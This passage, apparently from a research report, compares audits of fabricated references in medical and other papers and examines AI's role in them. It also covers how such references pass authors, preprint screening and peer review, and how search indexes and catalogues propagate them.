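This method can compare against full years from before ChatGPT, a big advantage over the Lancet audit, which starts in January 2023. Its weakness is that the excess also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2022. Catalogues take time to add new works, so a real paper from 2025 could go unmatched when one from 2019 would not. Authors could also have started to cite more local journals or informal sources. The excess is small enough for such effects to matter. Before the Google Scholar step, 1.54% of all references were unmatched, several times the final excess in PMC.

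Zhao and colleagues nevertheless regard their numbers as a lower bound. Further tests gave consistent results, and their matching allowed for spelling and formatting mistakes. The Google Scholar rule can also lead to an undercount, because it can count a fabricated reference as real if several papers copy it.

### Nature's check by hand

Naddaf and Quill report a third estimate, which *Nature*'s news team made with Grounded AI, a British company that sells reference-checking software to publishers. Grounded AI drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers per month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The sample covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers.

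The company's tool, Veracity, searched for each reference and flagged serious problems, such as a title that did not match its DOI. Grounded AI then gave each publication a risk score based on how many references had serious problems and how closely those problems resembled a language model's errors. To learn what such errors look like, the company had used two AI models to write 20,000 artificial papers and recorded the errors in their references.

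*Nature*'s journalists manually checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. For each doubtful reference, they followed the link or DOI, searched the web, and then looked through the archives of the cited journal. In 65 publications, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The journalists could not decide about the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

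If the rate of 65 in 4,000 applies to all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain a fabricated reference. Because there are so few confirmed cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 90,000 to 145,000.

The larger uncertainty is whether the sample represents the whole literature. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the analytics company Digital Science thinks the true number is almost certainly higher, because big publishers have more resources for checking references than small ones. The journalists also stopped at 100 publications, although the tool had found some risk in a few hundred more. The figure could be too high for medicine, because the sample also includes fields such as computer science, where authors use language models heavily.

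Of the three results, this is the easiest to trust within its scope, because people looked up the references in the relevant cases. It is also by far the smallest.

### Why two estimates for the same archive differ twentyfold

In the Lancet audit, Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers, or about 39 per paper. Their rate for the end of 2025, 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, is therefore 0.013% of checked references, or one in about 7,700. The corresponding rate in the PMC part of Zhao's study is 0.27%, or one in 370.

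| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, PMC part | Naddaf and Quill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | All open-access PMC papers, 2023 to early 2026 | Random 10% of PMC papers, 2020 to 2025 | About 4,000 publications from 2025, five publishers, all subjects |
| What the team counted | References with a PMID and a title in none of four databases | Unmatched titles above the level before 2023 | Publications with a reference that a hand search could not find |
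| Share of references | 0.013% (end of 2025) | 0.27% (August 2025) | Not measured |
| Share of papers affected | 0.22% (2025) | At least 2 percentage points higher than before | 1.6% (2025) |

The most important difference is probably the PMID. Most real medical journal articles have one. A fabricated reference doesn't, so it can enter the Lancet audit only if a person or program gave it another paper's PMID. Language models sometimes do this, but more than half of the fabricated references that Seifi and Seyfi examined had neither a DOI nor a PMID.

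A low fabrication rate among the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues left out could explain the gap. Zhao's rate implies about 14 fabricated references per 100 papers, while the Lancet audit found about 0.5 per 100. The excluded references come to about 11.5 per paper, and if 1.1% of them were fabricated, that alone would make the two studies agree. Nobody has checked whether the share is that high, but it is plausible because the excluded group should contain most of the fabricated references.

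A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article argues that the PMIDs may be misleading. Few journals ask authors to supply them, so publishers or PMC probably add many of them with software that looks for the closest match. If so, the audit mainly caught fabricated references that the software had matched to a wrong paper and missed those for which it had found no match. The reader doesn't estimate how often this happens, but did find more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for reference lists in which "Doe J" and "Smith J" appear as co-authors. One of these articles, in a materials science journal outside PubMed, had at least nine fabricated references.

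Strict filters also explain part of the difference. Each step of the Lancet audit removes doubtful cases, and so does a search of Google Scholar, which lists some works only because other papers cite them. Filters like these would have to discard 19 of every 20 fabricated references to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

The rest of the difference may come from Zhao's estimate, which is an excess over a baseline, not a count of confirmed cases. If the 14 excess references per 100 papers were spread as in the Lancet audit, at about 1.4 per affected paper, roughly one PMC paper in ten would contain a fabricated reference. *Nature*'s hand check confirmed fabricated references in 1.6% of publications. To reach one in ten, almost all of the few hundred publications that it did not check would have to contain one too.

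This is possible but not very likely. The affected papers may instead contain several fabricated references each, most of which the Lancet audit would have missed because they have no PMID. Zhao's rate could then be right with far fewer affected papers. Either Zhao's PMC figure is somewhat too high or fabricated references cluster within papers more than the Lancet audit suggests.

The Lancet's figure of one in 458 papers for 2025 is almost certainly too low, because *Nature* confirmed by hand that about seven times that share of papers from large, well-staffed publishers had fabricated references. A reasonable guess is that 1–2% of medical papers from 2025 contain one. This guess relies on *Nature*'s sample, which was not limited to medicine, and the true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

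The risk for a single reference is much smaller. Even at Zhao's rate, a reference picked at random from a recent PMC paper has about a 1 in 370 chance of being one of the new fabrications. It is far more likely to have a wrong page number or to fail to support the sentence it follows.

### What audits in other fields add

Computer scientists have audited their own literature more often than medical researchers have, partly because their papers are easy to download in bulk. *GhostCite* (2026) covers 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from 2020 to 2025 and also reports that invalid references are increasing. Naddaf and Quill cite an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences. The share of papers with at least one reference that the analysts could not trace rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

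The 2025 share is much closer to *Nature*'s 1.6% for that year than to the *Lancet*'s 0.22%. Computer scientists probably use language models more than doctors do, so the share is more useful for showing what a check without the PMID restriction finds than for predicting the rate in medicine.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, gives a better idea of how much an automated search can overstate the problem. The software and first checks left 464 candidate references. After checking these by hand, the researchers classified 30 of them, in 14 papers, as hallucinated. They were deliberately conservative, so some of the other 434 may also be fabricated, but reporting all the candidates would have given a number about 15 times as large.

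Their definition is also broader than the one the medical audits use. For example, it includes a reference that gives a real paper's title and venue correctly but lists entirely wrong authors. The Lancet team would count that as a reference to an existing work.

All 30 fabricated references were in recent papers. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the researchers confirmed 3 in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, across seven publications. One 2025 paper at a smaller British and Irish conference had seven. These counts are small, but people checked each case, and the counts rose at about the same time as the much larger automated counts in medicine.

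No comparable hand count exists for a random sample of medical papers alone. Zhao's medical data end in August 2025 and the Lancet audit's data end in February 2026, so neither includes papers written with models from the second half of 2026.

### Is AI the cause?

Topaz and colleagues did not determine what caused the rise. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists this among the audit's limits and gives paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI tools as possible causes. Topaz told Fortune (2026) that not all the fabricated references came from AI, but that "it's very reasonable that AI is highly associated with them now".

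His main argument is timing. Language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and a medical paper takes about 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. By his reasoning, papers written with AI would reach PMC in large numbers from mid-2024, when the rate of fabricated references rose sharply.

The dates fit less well than this suggests. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and 200 days later it was only June 2023. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 19% of PMC research papers already had some AI-assisted text in 2023, rising to 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. The estimates are based on 379 words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT. The study used the years 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would contain these words if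 nobody used AI, then estimated AI use from the surplus.

Preprints also weaken the publication-delay argument. They go online soon after authors finish them, yet Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise in mid-2024 for preprints too. Something other than slow journals must have delayed the rise by over a year.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that fabricated references increased because AI tools changed. The early chatbots mostly helped with wording, while later ones could search the web and assemble a bibliography, so authors may have started to use them for references as well as prose. But models that search fabricate a smaller share of their references than models that answer from memory, so this explanation requires that authors delegated enough additional references to raise the total anyway. That could well have happened, though neither team has data on how authors made their reference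 lists.

Holzwarth's numbers do fit the broad trend. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of papers with signs of AI-assisted writing grew fourfold, and the share with a fabricated reference in the Lancet audit grew sixfold. If three quarters of the 2025 papers had AI-assisted text and one or two in a hundred had a fabricated reference, the great majority of authors who used AI either did not ask it for references or removed the false ones.

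More direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who estimated from the wording of arXiv abstracts how heavily authors had used language models and compared this with the excess of unmatched references. Subfields with more AI use had a larger excess, with a correlation of 0.44, and so did individual papers with more AI use. The correlation means that AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. We would expect a link this loose if only some uses of AI produce references. The analysis covers only arXiv, which contains little medicine, and the link may partly reflect careless authors who both use AI heavily and check references poorly.

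Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the reference problems of 2025 differ in kind from those his team saw before language models spread. Morley's company sells tools for finding AI errors, and Weber-Boer cautions that human and machine errors often overlap. But his observation agrees with the laboratory tests, in which models combine real authors and journals with plausible titles. The invented papers attributed to real urologists fit that pattern much better than they fit copying errors.

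The main rival explanation is paper mills, and the audit found some support for it. Besides the 11 papers that share two core authors, the team's website describes one publisher whose rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabricated references were concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, where other researchers have found paper mills and weak peer review, but he declined to name the publishers. As another reader pointed out, the audit covered only open-access articles, so it cannot show that subscription journals do better.

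The distribution of fabricated references across papers is evidence against paper mills as the main source. If mills generated whole papers with AI and checked nothing, many papers should have long lists of false references. In PMC, Zhao and colleagues found that papers with at least half of their references unmatched became only 0.018 percentage points more common, while papers with up to a tenth unmatched became 1.43 points more common. This looks like the result of many ordinary authors missing one or two false references. The evidence is not conclusive, since a mill could also use real references for most of a list. Mills use language models too, so a fabricated reference in a mill's paper may come from both the mill and a language model.

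If PMC added more journals with poor checks after 2023, its overall rate of fabricated references would rise even if every journal's own rate stayed the same. The Lancet letter mentions this possibility but does not test it, which would require following a fixed group of journals through the whole period. Preprint servers provide a partial test, because changes in PMC's list of journals cannot affect them. Their rates rose too, so indexing is unlikely to explain most of the rise, though it may have added to it in PMC.

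Some fabricated references predate ChatGPT. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) found one on an education topic, which most people would have blamed on ChatGPT, in the reference lists of papers dated 2019 and 2021. The rate of fabricated references was therefore above zero before ChatGPT, and some of the Lancet audit's cases from 2023 may have nothing to do with AI.

Language models very likely caused most of the increase, given the stable level before 2023, the rise in four separate archives, the link with AI-assisted writing and the kind of errors involved. How much of the increase passed through paper mills is unknown. This evidence does not show where a particular reference came from, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) points out about both large audits.

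Asking a model to reproduce a fabricated reference does not help identify where the reference came from either. The 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested rarely reproduced published fabrications, so a model that fails to reproduce one may still have generated it. An editor who wants to know the source has to ask the paper's authors.

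## How fabricated references get past authors, preprint servers and peer review

A fabricated reference has to get past the paper's authors, sometimes a preprint server, and then editors and peer reviewers before it appears in a journal. *GhostCite* surveyed 94 researchers found through social media and leading conferences, mostly in computing. Of these, 91.5% said authors were mainly responsible for accurate references, 3.2% said reviewers and 2.1% said publishers.

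### What authors check

Topaz told 林 that he had checked the references in his own commentary through several rounds of revision because he knew that chatbots invent them. CBS News reports in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that one invented reference still got past him and several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

An author can check every reference and still submit a fabricated one if a chatbot adds it afterwards. A chatbot that polishes a text usually writes the passage out again, including the references, so each round can add a fabricated reference to a list that was correct before. A reader who commented on a Retraction Watch article had asked a language model only to convert a bibliography from one citation style to another, and it inserted works that did not exist. The reader noticed them before publication, but only after sending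 out a draft, and the peer reviewers had missed them.

The more familiar route starts when authors ask a chatbot for sources. The dental paper that cited Cabanac was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices, and its authors also used ChatGPT to look for references. One of them, Brett Duane of Trinity College Dublin, told Naddaf and Quill that the team had independently verified all of these references and had added the faulty one by accident during drafting.

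Either nobody checked that reference or the check was too lenient. The reference could easily have passed a lenient check, because a search for its title would probably have brought up Cabanac's real preprint, which has a similar title. Only someone who also compared the journal or followed the DOI would have seen the problem.

In the *GhostCite* survey, 41.5% of respondents admitted that they paste in ready-made bibliography entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, although 31 said they came across invented references often or very often. Yet 86.7% also reported that they verify their references. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true share of careless authors is probably higher than these answers suggest.

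### What preprint servers screen for

bioRxiv (2022) and medRxiv (2022), the main preprint servers for biology and clinical medicine, both described their screening in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. On both servers, staff first check that the submission is complete and that it is a research paper within the server's scope. Software compares the text with published material to find plagiarism. A volunteer scientist or clinician then considers whether the manuscript really presents research in the field and whether posting it could harm the public.

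medRxiv's staff also look for ethics approval, a registration number for clinical trials, and details that could identify a patient. The whole process took one or two days at bioRxiv and two to four at medRxiv. Neither description mentions looking up references, and medRxiv tells users that authors are "solely responsible" for what they post.

Both servers reject narrative reviews, which summarise the literature without a fixed search plan. This rule probably keeps out some fabricated references by accident, since the Lancet audit found more fabricated references per paper in reviews than in other articles.

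The best measurement of how well screening stops fabricated references comes from arXiv, which hosts little medicine. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the estimated rate of fabricated references in rejected manuscripts had reached 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation.

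These two results are consistent if the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the fabricated ones. Moderators do not audit reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany fabricated references. The data end before May 2026, when arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit hallucinated references, as Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports.

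No comparable figure appears to exist for bioRxiv or medRxiv, but a rough estimate is possible for bioRxiv, which declined about 5% of submissions in 2022. If those manuscripts had 4.5 times the usual rate of fabricated references, as at arXiv, declining them would stop about a fifth of all fabricated references submitted to bioRxiv. The real share is probably smaller, because bioRxiv declines some manuscripts only for being outside its scope, which has little to do with reference quality.

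### What peer reviewers look at

Reviewers judge whether a study's methods are sound and its conclusions follow, but they seldom look up its sources. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 from two branches of computing. The interviewees called references important but gave checking them a low priority, and each checked only some. Fang and colleagues also read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six major conferences. Only one encouraged reviewers to look up cited works, and it gave no number.

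Of the 30 reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Reviewers who do become suspicious may not tell the editor, since 44.4% of respondents said that they ignore a suspicious reference or only check it privately.

Both surveys cover computing, but reference error rates from before language models suggest that medical reviewers are no more careful. CIDRAP reports that the Lancet team cites reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles, and concludes that checking references is not a standard part of peer review.

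Lack of time is the obvious reason. A reviewer writes in *From existence checking to semantic auditing* that a paper commonly cites fifty or more works, while journals often give unpaid reviewers only ten days or two weeks. At three minutes per reference, checking fifty would take two and a half hours. Doubtful references take much longer. The *GhostCite* team needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 references that its software had flagged, about 160 each.

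Fabricated references also tend to include names that a reviewer would trust. Zhao and colleagues tried to link the authors named in arXiv's unmatched references to real researchers. Many names matched nobody, but those that did belonged to people with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references. A reviewer who recognises such a name may take it as a sign that the reference is sound.

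Expertise in AI does not seem to help much in catching fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes 100 of them in 53 papers that the leading AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, after three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

### How many survive from preprint to journal

Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references with the versions that journals later published and PMC archived. They report that 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints remained in the published versions. Neither the authors, who had months to reread their work, nor the reviewers or journal staff had removed them.

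All five publishers in *Nature*'s analysis told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing. Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, flags possible reference problems in about 5% of the manuscripts it receives, though some turn out to be harmless. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

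Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI, says that when publishers try his company's tool on submissions, it flags about ten times as many references as it does in published papers. Naddaf and Quill take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of such references before publication.

Both results can be right, because Zhao and colleagues could trace only preprints that a journal had published. If an editor rejects a manuscript for its false references and no other journal takes it, there is no published version to compare. Suppose authors submit 1,000 manuscripts with one fabricated reference each, and journals publish 120 of them. If 85% of the fabricated references in those 120 survive, about 100 of the original 1,000 are published. That is a drop of about 90%, as Shockman's comparison suggests, but anyone who traces only the published papers will find that 85% survived.

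The example also shows why a tenfold drop is weak evidence that publishers check references well. Journals reject many manuscripts for poor methods or dull results, and false references probably accompany such faults, as they did at arXiv. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Retraction Watch has reported on a paper that one journal rejected over its use of AI and another later published almost unchanged. A manuscript submitted to four journals in turn can be flagged four times as a submission but only once as a published paper, which makes the drop look larger than it is. Shockman's figure also counts flags, not confirmed fabrications, and his company sells the tool.

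Some of the unmatched references behind the 85.3% survival rate are real works that the catalogues miss. Authors have no reason to delete real sources, so nearly all of these would remain in the published version and push the rate up. If half of the traced references were real and 95% of those stayed, then 76% of the fabricated ones must have stayed to give 85.3% overall. If four fifths were real and the same 95% stayed, fewer than half of the fabricated ones would have stayed.

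Other matching failures would lower the survival rate. Software may garble a title in the preprint's file but read it correctly in PMC's, so that a real reference seems to have disappeared between the two versions.

Zhao and colleagues know that language models did not invent every unmatched reference. When they compare authors, they give each unmatched reference a probability of having been invented by a language model, based on how far the unmatched rate had risen by the time of the paper. This correction can improve an average, but it cannot identify which references in the 2,241 preprints were false. Looking up a few hundred by hand would show which of those were. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that most fabricated references in papers that journals accept make it into print, though the share could be well below 85%.

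### Whose papers contain them

Most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references and otherwise look normal, but their authors tend to have published less than other authors. Zhao and colleagues compared these papers with others from the same field and time, counting how many papers the last author, usually the senior one in medicine and biology, had published up to 2022. Last authors on affected papers had 27.4% fewer earlier publications than the comparison group in PMC and 62.6% fewer on bioRxiv. The results were similar for other author positions.

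Inexperienced authors know less of the literature, so an invented title is less likely to seem odd to them. They may also use language models more, and comparing them with experienced authors cannot separate these explanations. The gap between the two groups is modest in PMC, where many established researchers have also published fabricated references.

By 2025, authors who cited fabricated references had largely closed the gap in output with the comparison group. Their output had increased 1.33 times as much as the comparison group's in PMC and 2.22 times as much on bioRxiv. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models let inexperienced or sloppy researchers produce many more papers. That may be part of the explanation, but early-career researchers usually publish more over time, with or without AI, and the comparison group was not matched for career stage.

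Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates of fabricated references than papers by large teams. Large teams have more people who might notice a strange reference, but they also tend to be more experienced and better funded.

A journal's prestige is only a weak guide to how often its references are fabricated. Zhao and colleagues sorted PMC's journals into ten groups by how often their papers became highly cited. The bottom group had a clearly higher rate of fabricated references than the rest, and the top group a clearly lower one. In the eight groups between them, 0.11% to 0.24% of references were fabricated, with no consistent trend. Topaz found that fabricated references cluster at certain large open-access publishers. The two findings are compatible because such a publisher can own journals at many levels of prestige, and two journals with similar citation counts can check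 manuscripts very differently.

### Careless authors and paper mills

The number of fabricated references in a paper is a poor guide to how they got there. One of the highest proportions on record is in an article on the psychological burden of an ileostomy, published in the Springer Nature journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. An ileostomy is an operation that brings the small intestine out through an opening in the abdomen. Retraction Watch reports that a psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England could not find two of the article's references and asked Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian, for help. Waite checked the journal issues cited and found different articles there. She then searched for every reference on the list and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist.

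The sole author, also a psychologist, told Retraction Watch that she had worked on the article for five years and had used AI, among other tools, to draft it. Each new draft introduced invented references. She deleted some and kept others to check later, in case they were real but hard to find. She said she then submitted the wrong draft, and mentioned a brain injury that affects her attention to detail.

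She sent the reporters a new list of 21 sources, but they could verify only four. She then sent a third list of 25, all apparently real. Her account describes a mistake, and nobody has shown that it was anything worse. But because she replaced the references twice and changed nothing else in the article, a reader cannot tell which studies, if any, its claims came from.

The urology paper with 18 fabricated references out of 30 is harder to interpret, because its authors have not publicly explained them. All 18 were dated 2023 or 2024. A chatbot without search could easily produce such a list if asked for recent work on the paper's narrow surgical topic, so one careless session is enough to explain the fabricated references. They are still hard to excuse, because anyone who had tried to read the paper's sources would have found that more than half were missing.

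The 11 papers that shared two core authors look suspicious only as a group. They averaged about 1.4 fabricated references each, the same as affected papers in the whole audit. According to CIDRAP, the false references were about gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and biomarkers from gut bacteria. Few researchers have the expertise to write about all three, but a paper mill could easily do so. Topaz said he worries more about series like this than about single bad papers. The pattern doesn't prove that a paper mill was involved, since two people with a chatbot could have produced the same papers themselves.

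If a mill did produce the papers, nobody may have checked the references before submission. Everyone else relies on the authors to do this, but people who buy a place on an author list may never have read the manuscript. A reviewer who sees only one paper from the series also has little reason to be suspicious, because the evidence is in the other ten.

It is unclear how much of the problem comes from paper mills. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many papers with one or two fabricated references probably result from honest mistakes by authors who did not check what an AI tool gave them. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors can document an innocent cause, such as a translation tool that altered the references, but that false references more often reflect broader problems with a paper. Topaz's description is more likely to fit the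 typical case, because his audit also included papers that nobody had questioned, while Graf probably sees mostly papers that had already raised concern. However, Topaz was judging from reference lists and did not investigate the authors.

Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct includes intent, which journals cannot judge and must leave to the author's institution. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that whether a false reference is misconduct also depends on its role. In their view, an invented reference is not plagiarism, because it takes nothing from anyone, but it can count as fabricated data in a review or a study of citations, where the references are the data.

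## How search engines and AI search tools pick up fabricated material

Soon after a journal posts a paper online, search engines and citation indexes process its reference list to link it to other papers and count citations. Their software treats each reference as pointing to an existing work, so a fabricated reference can get its own search result.

### From reference list to search result

Suppose a journal publishes a paper that cites the invented review by Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Going by the account that Tay, a librarian, gives of how citation indexes work, this is what would happen next:

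1. A search engine's crawler, a program that collects web pages, finds the paper and adds it to the index.
2. Software locates the bibliography and splits it into separate references, each with authors, a title, a journal and a year.
3. The software looks for the cited review among the works already in the index. It has to accept near matches, because authors abbreviate journal names and misspell each other's names.
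4. If it finds no match, it either drops the reference or turns it into a new record. Google Scholar does the latter, at least for some references.
5. A student who doubts the reference searches for its title. She finds a result with the same authors, journal and year, and a list of the papers that cite it.

The record in step 4 is a citation-only entry, created because another paper cites the work. It has no document attached. Google Scholar puts the word "citation" in front of the title and usually gives no link. Its *Search Help* defines these results as articles that other scholarly articles mention "but which we haven't found online". Users can hide them by unticking a box.

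Citation-only entries are useful because many real works, such as old books and reports that exist only in print, have no online copy for a crawler to find. Tay's blog posts have such entries because scholars have cited them. A searcher therefore can't conclude from the label alone that a work is invented.

Google does not publish how many papers must cite a work before it gets an entry in Google Scholar. Tay suspects it takes several. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues took precautions against references that have an entry only because one paper cites them, which suggests that a single citation can be enough.

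Google Scholar could still show an entry for a fabricated reference long after a journal removes the reference from a paper. According to Google Scholar, a correction on a publisher's website usually takes six to nine months to reach its records, and sometimes over a year.

The invented education paper that Tay investigated had 43 citations in Google Scholar. He thinks some authors found the entry there and cited it, others copied the reference from earlier papers, and the rest got it from chatbots. Copying was common long before chatbots. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it.

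Tay then asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-5.2 Instant at the time, to find the invented paper. It answered that the paper existed and gave a source, but the source was another journal's web page that only cited the paper. The paid version, using GPT-5.2 in its slower reasoning mode, sometimes identified the reference as false because it found the social media post that had drawn attention to it. Its answer changed with the wording of the question.

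ChatGPT probably never saw the Google Scholar entry, since Google blocks most automated access. Citation-only entries mainly mislead people, while AI tools are more likely to find the papers and web pages that repeat the reference. Tay adds that entries can spread beyond Google Scholar through library search systems and reference managers.

### How fast citation-only entries are growing

Zhao and colleagues identified the references in their four archives that matched nothing in OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar and had no record of an actual document in Google Scholar. They then counted those that Google Scholar still listed as a citation, or whose exact title appeared in another paper there. The share of references with only this kind of trace has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives.

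In the PMC chart, the share of references that are citation-only rose from about 0.6% to 1.1% between 2022 and 2025. Even in 2025, more than half of these were probably obscure but real works, which already made up the background before the rise. A PMC reference that appears only as a citation entry is therefore suspicious, but the work may still be real.

The rise also does not show that authors are copying fabricated references from each other. Zhao and colleagues counted a reference even if only one paper cited it, so the total would rise if fabricated references became more common and nobody copied them. Measuring copying would require counting how many of the new entries are cited by two or more independent papers. Tay's example, with 43 citations, shows that a fabricated reference can be copied many times, but not that this happens often.

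Google Scholar's citation-only entries already complicate audits. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if it had such an entry with at least three citations, or if its title appeared in at least three records. If copying false references becomes common, this rule will accept more of them every year, and the study's estimate will fall further below the true figure.

In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues checked more than 3,200 papers from 2023 to 2025, mostly about AI in education, and found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. They were most surprised that Google Scholar appeared to confirm works they could not find anywhere, because other papers had cited those works.

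### How PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar differ

Other indexes handle unmatched references differently, and for a fabricated reference this matters more than how large the index is.

| Index | What it does with a reference it cannot match | What a search for the invented title finds |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Nothing, because it holds records of articles and not of references to them | No record |
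| Crossref | Keeps it with the citing paper's data and tries to match it again later | No separate record |
| OpenAlex | Drops it | No record |
| Semantic Scholar | Does not appear to display it | No record |
| Scopus and Web of Science | Keep it in a separate search for cited references | Nothing in an ordinary search, but an entry in the separate one |
| Google Scholar | Can create a citation-only entry | An entry with a title, authors and a citation count |

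PubMed is the safest of these tools for a doctor checking a doubtful reference, as long as the reference is to a journal article that PubMed should cover. If a search for the title finds nothing, that is real evidence against the reference. The same result means little for a book chapter or a paper in a small regional journal, which PubMed often lacks.

OpenAlex's help page *Citations* explains that the catalogue first tries to match a reference by its DOI and, if there is none, by details such as the title. It discards references to works it does not contain. This protects the many research tools built on OpenAlex from entries that exist only as citations, but a fabricated reference that closely resembles a real paper can still be matched to that paper. It then counts as a citation, and anyone who follows the link will arrive at a genuine article.

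Cabanac learned of the faulty reference in the dental paper when Google Scholar notified him that somebody had cited his work, as Naddaf and Quill recount. Presumably the software had linked the garbled reference to his preprint. The loose match was useful here because the alert went to the one person certain to notice the mistake. Researchers named on an invented title seldom get such a warning.

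### Whether software attaches real identifiers to fabricated references

Language models sometimes attach a real DOI or PMID to a fabricated reference, but software can also add one after the author submits the manuscript.

When publishers register a paper with Crossref, they send its reference list, often without DOIs for the cited works. Crossref searches its records for each work and, if it finds a match, adds the DOI to the reference. It keeps a growing list of unmatched references and continues trying to match them. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025) describes how other services, including OpenAlex and the commercial database Dimensions, reuse these data. The paper is about a different abuse, tampering with registered reference lists, but it shows that errors at Crossref can spread to other services.

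Some journals add DOIs to the references on an article's web page. Crossref's *How do I create reference links* describes an add-on that does this for OJS, a program that many journals use to run their websites. The add-on looks up possible DOIs for plain-text references and displays them in the reference list. The journal's website could therefore add a DOI to an invented reference that the author submitted without one.

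Matching software makes mistakes with real references. In an older Crossref test, *Reference matching for real this time*, between 98% and 99% of the DOIs assigned by two algorithms were correct. Chemistry World reports a larger failure at Springer Nature, where articles numbered 1 received citations meant for other papers. Jan van Eck of Leiden University found similar errors on a smaller scale at other publishers and thinks Crossref's matching algorithm is the main cause.

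The 98% figure is of little help for fabricated references, though, because it is the share of assigned DOIs that are right when most of the references are real. Any DOI the software assigns to an invented work is wrong, so the relevant figure is how often it assigns one to such works. The invented Schleider review would be a hard case because it so closely resembles a real one.

Some published papers contain fabricated references with other papers' identifiers, including all those in the Lancet audit. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* gives more examples of DOIs that lead to the wrong paper, and lists AI tools, faulty text extraction and typing errors among the possible causes. Readers can't tell from either collection whether the language model, the author or the publisher's software attached the identifier.

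The evidence that software does this to fabricated references is indirect. The mechanism exists, it makes errors, and the result it would produce is common in print, but nobody appears to have observed it happening. A publisher could settle the question in a few days by comparing the reference lists authors submitted with the ones it published.

### Fabricated papers can enter almost any index

Search tools can pick up a fabricated paper more easily than a fabricated reference, because there is a document to collect. OpenAlex drops a reference to an unknown work, but if an online repository lists a paper that matches nothing in its catalogue, OpenAlex creates a new record for it. Google Scholar invites researchers to put papers on their personal websites so that its crawler can find them.

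*The Ghost Couple* (2026) shows how easily somebody can exploit such routes. It describes 1,655 records on Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, with invented authors, journals and publication dates. The publication dates vary, but almost all the records went online in March and April 2026, according to the registration logs. The most frequent author, with 77 papers, is "Elena Vasquez", a name that language models tend to choose for invented people.

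Zenodo gives every upload a DOI, so the DOIs of these records work and lead to the papers they are listed with. A checker that tests only whether a DOI works and whether the title matches would approve all of them. Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records by May 2026, but they are active in DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs and supplies data to catalogues including OpenAlex.

### Bixonimania

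The clearest case of invented research spreading through AI tools is bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up to show her students and others where chatbots get their information. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* retells the experiment, which Chris Stokel-Walker reported for *Nature*.

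In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about the condition, which supposedly came from looking at screens and caused sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids. The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The funding was credited to *The Lord of the Rings* and a "Galactic Triad", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one of the papers stated explicitly that all of it was made up.

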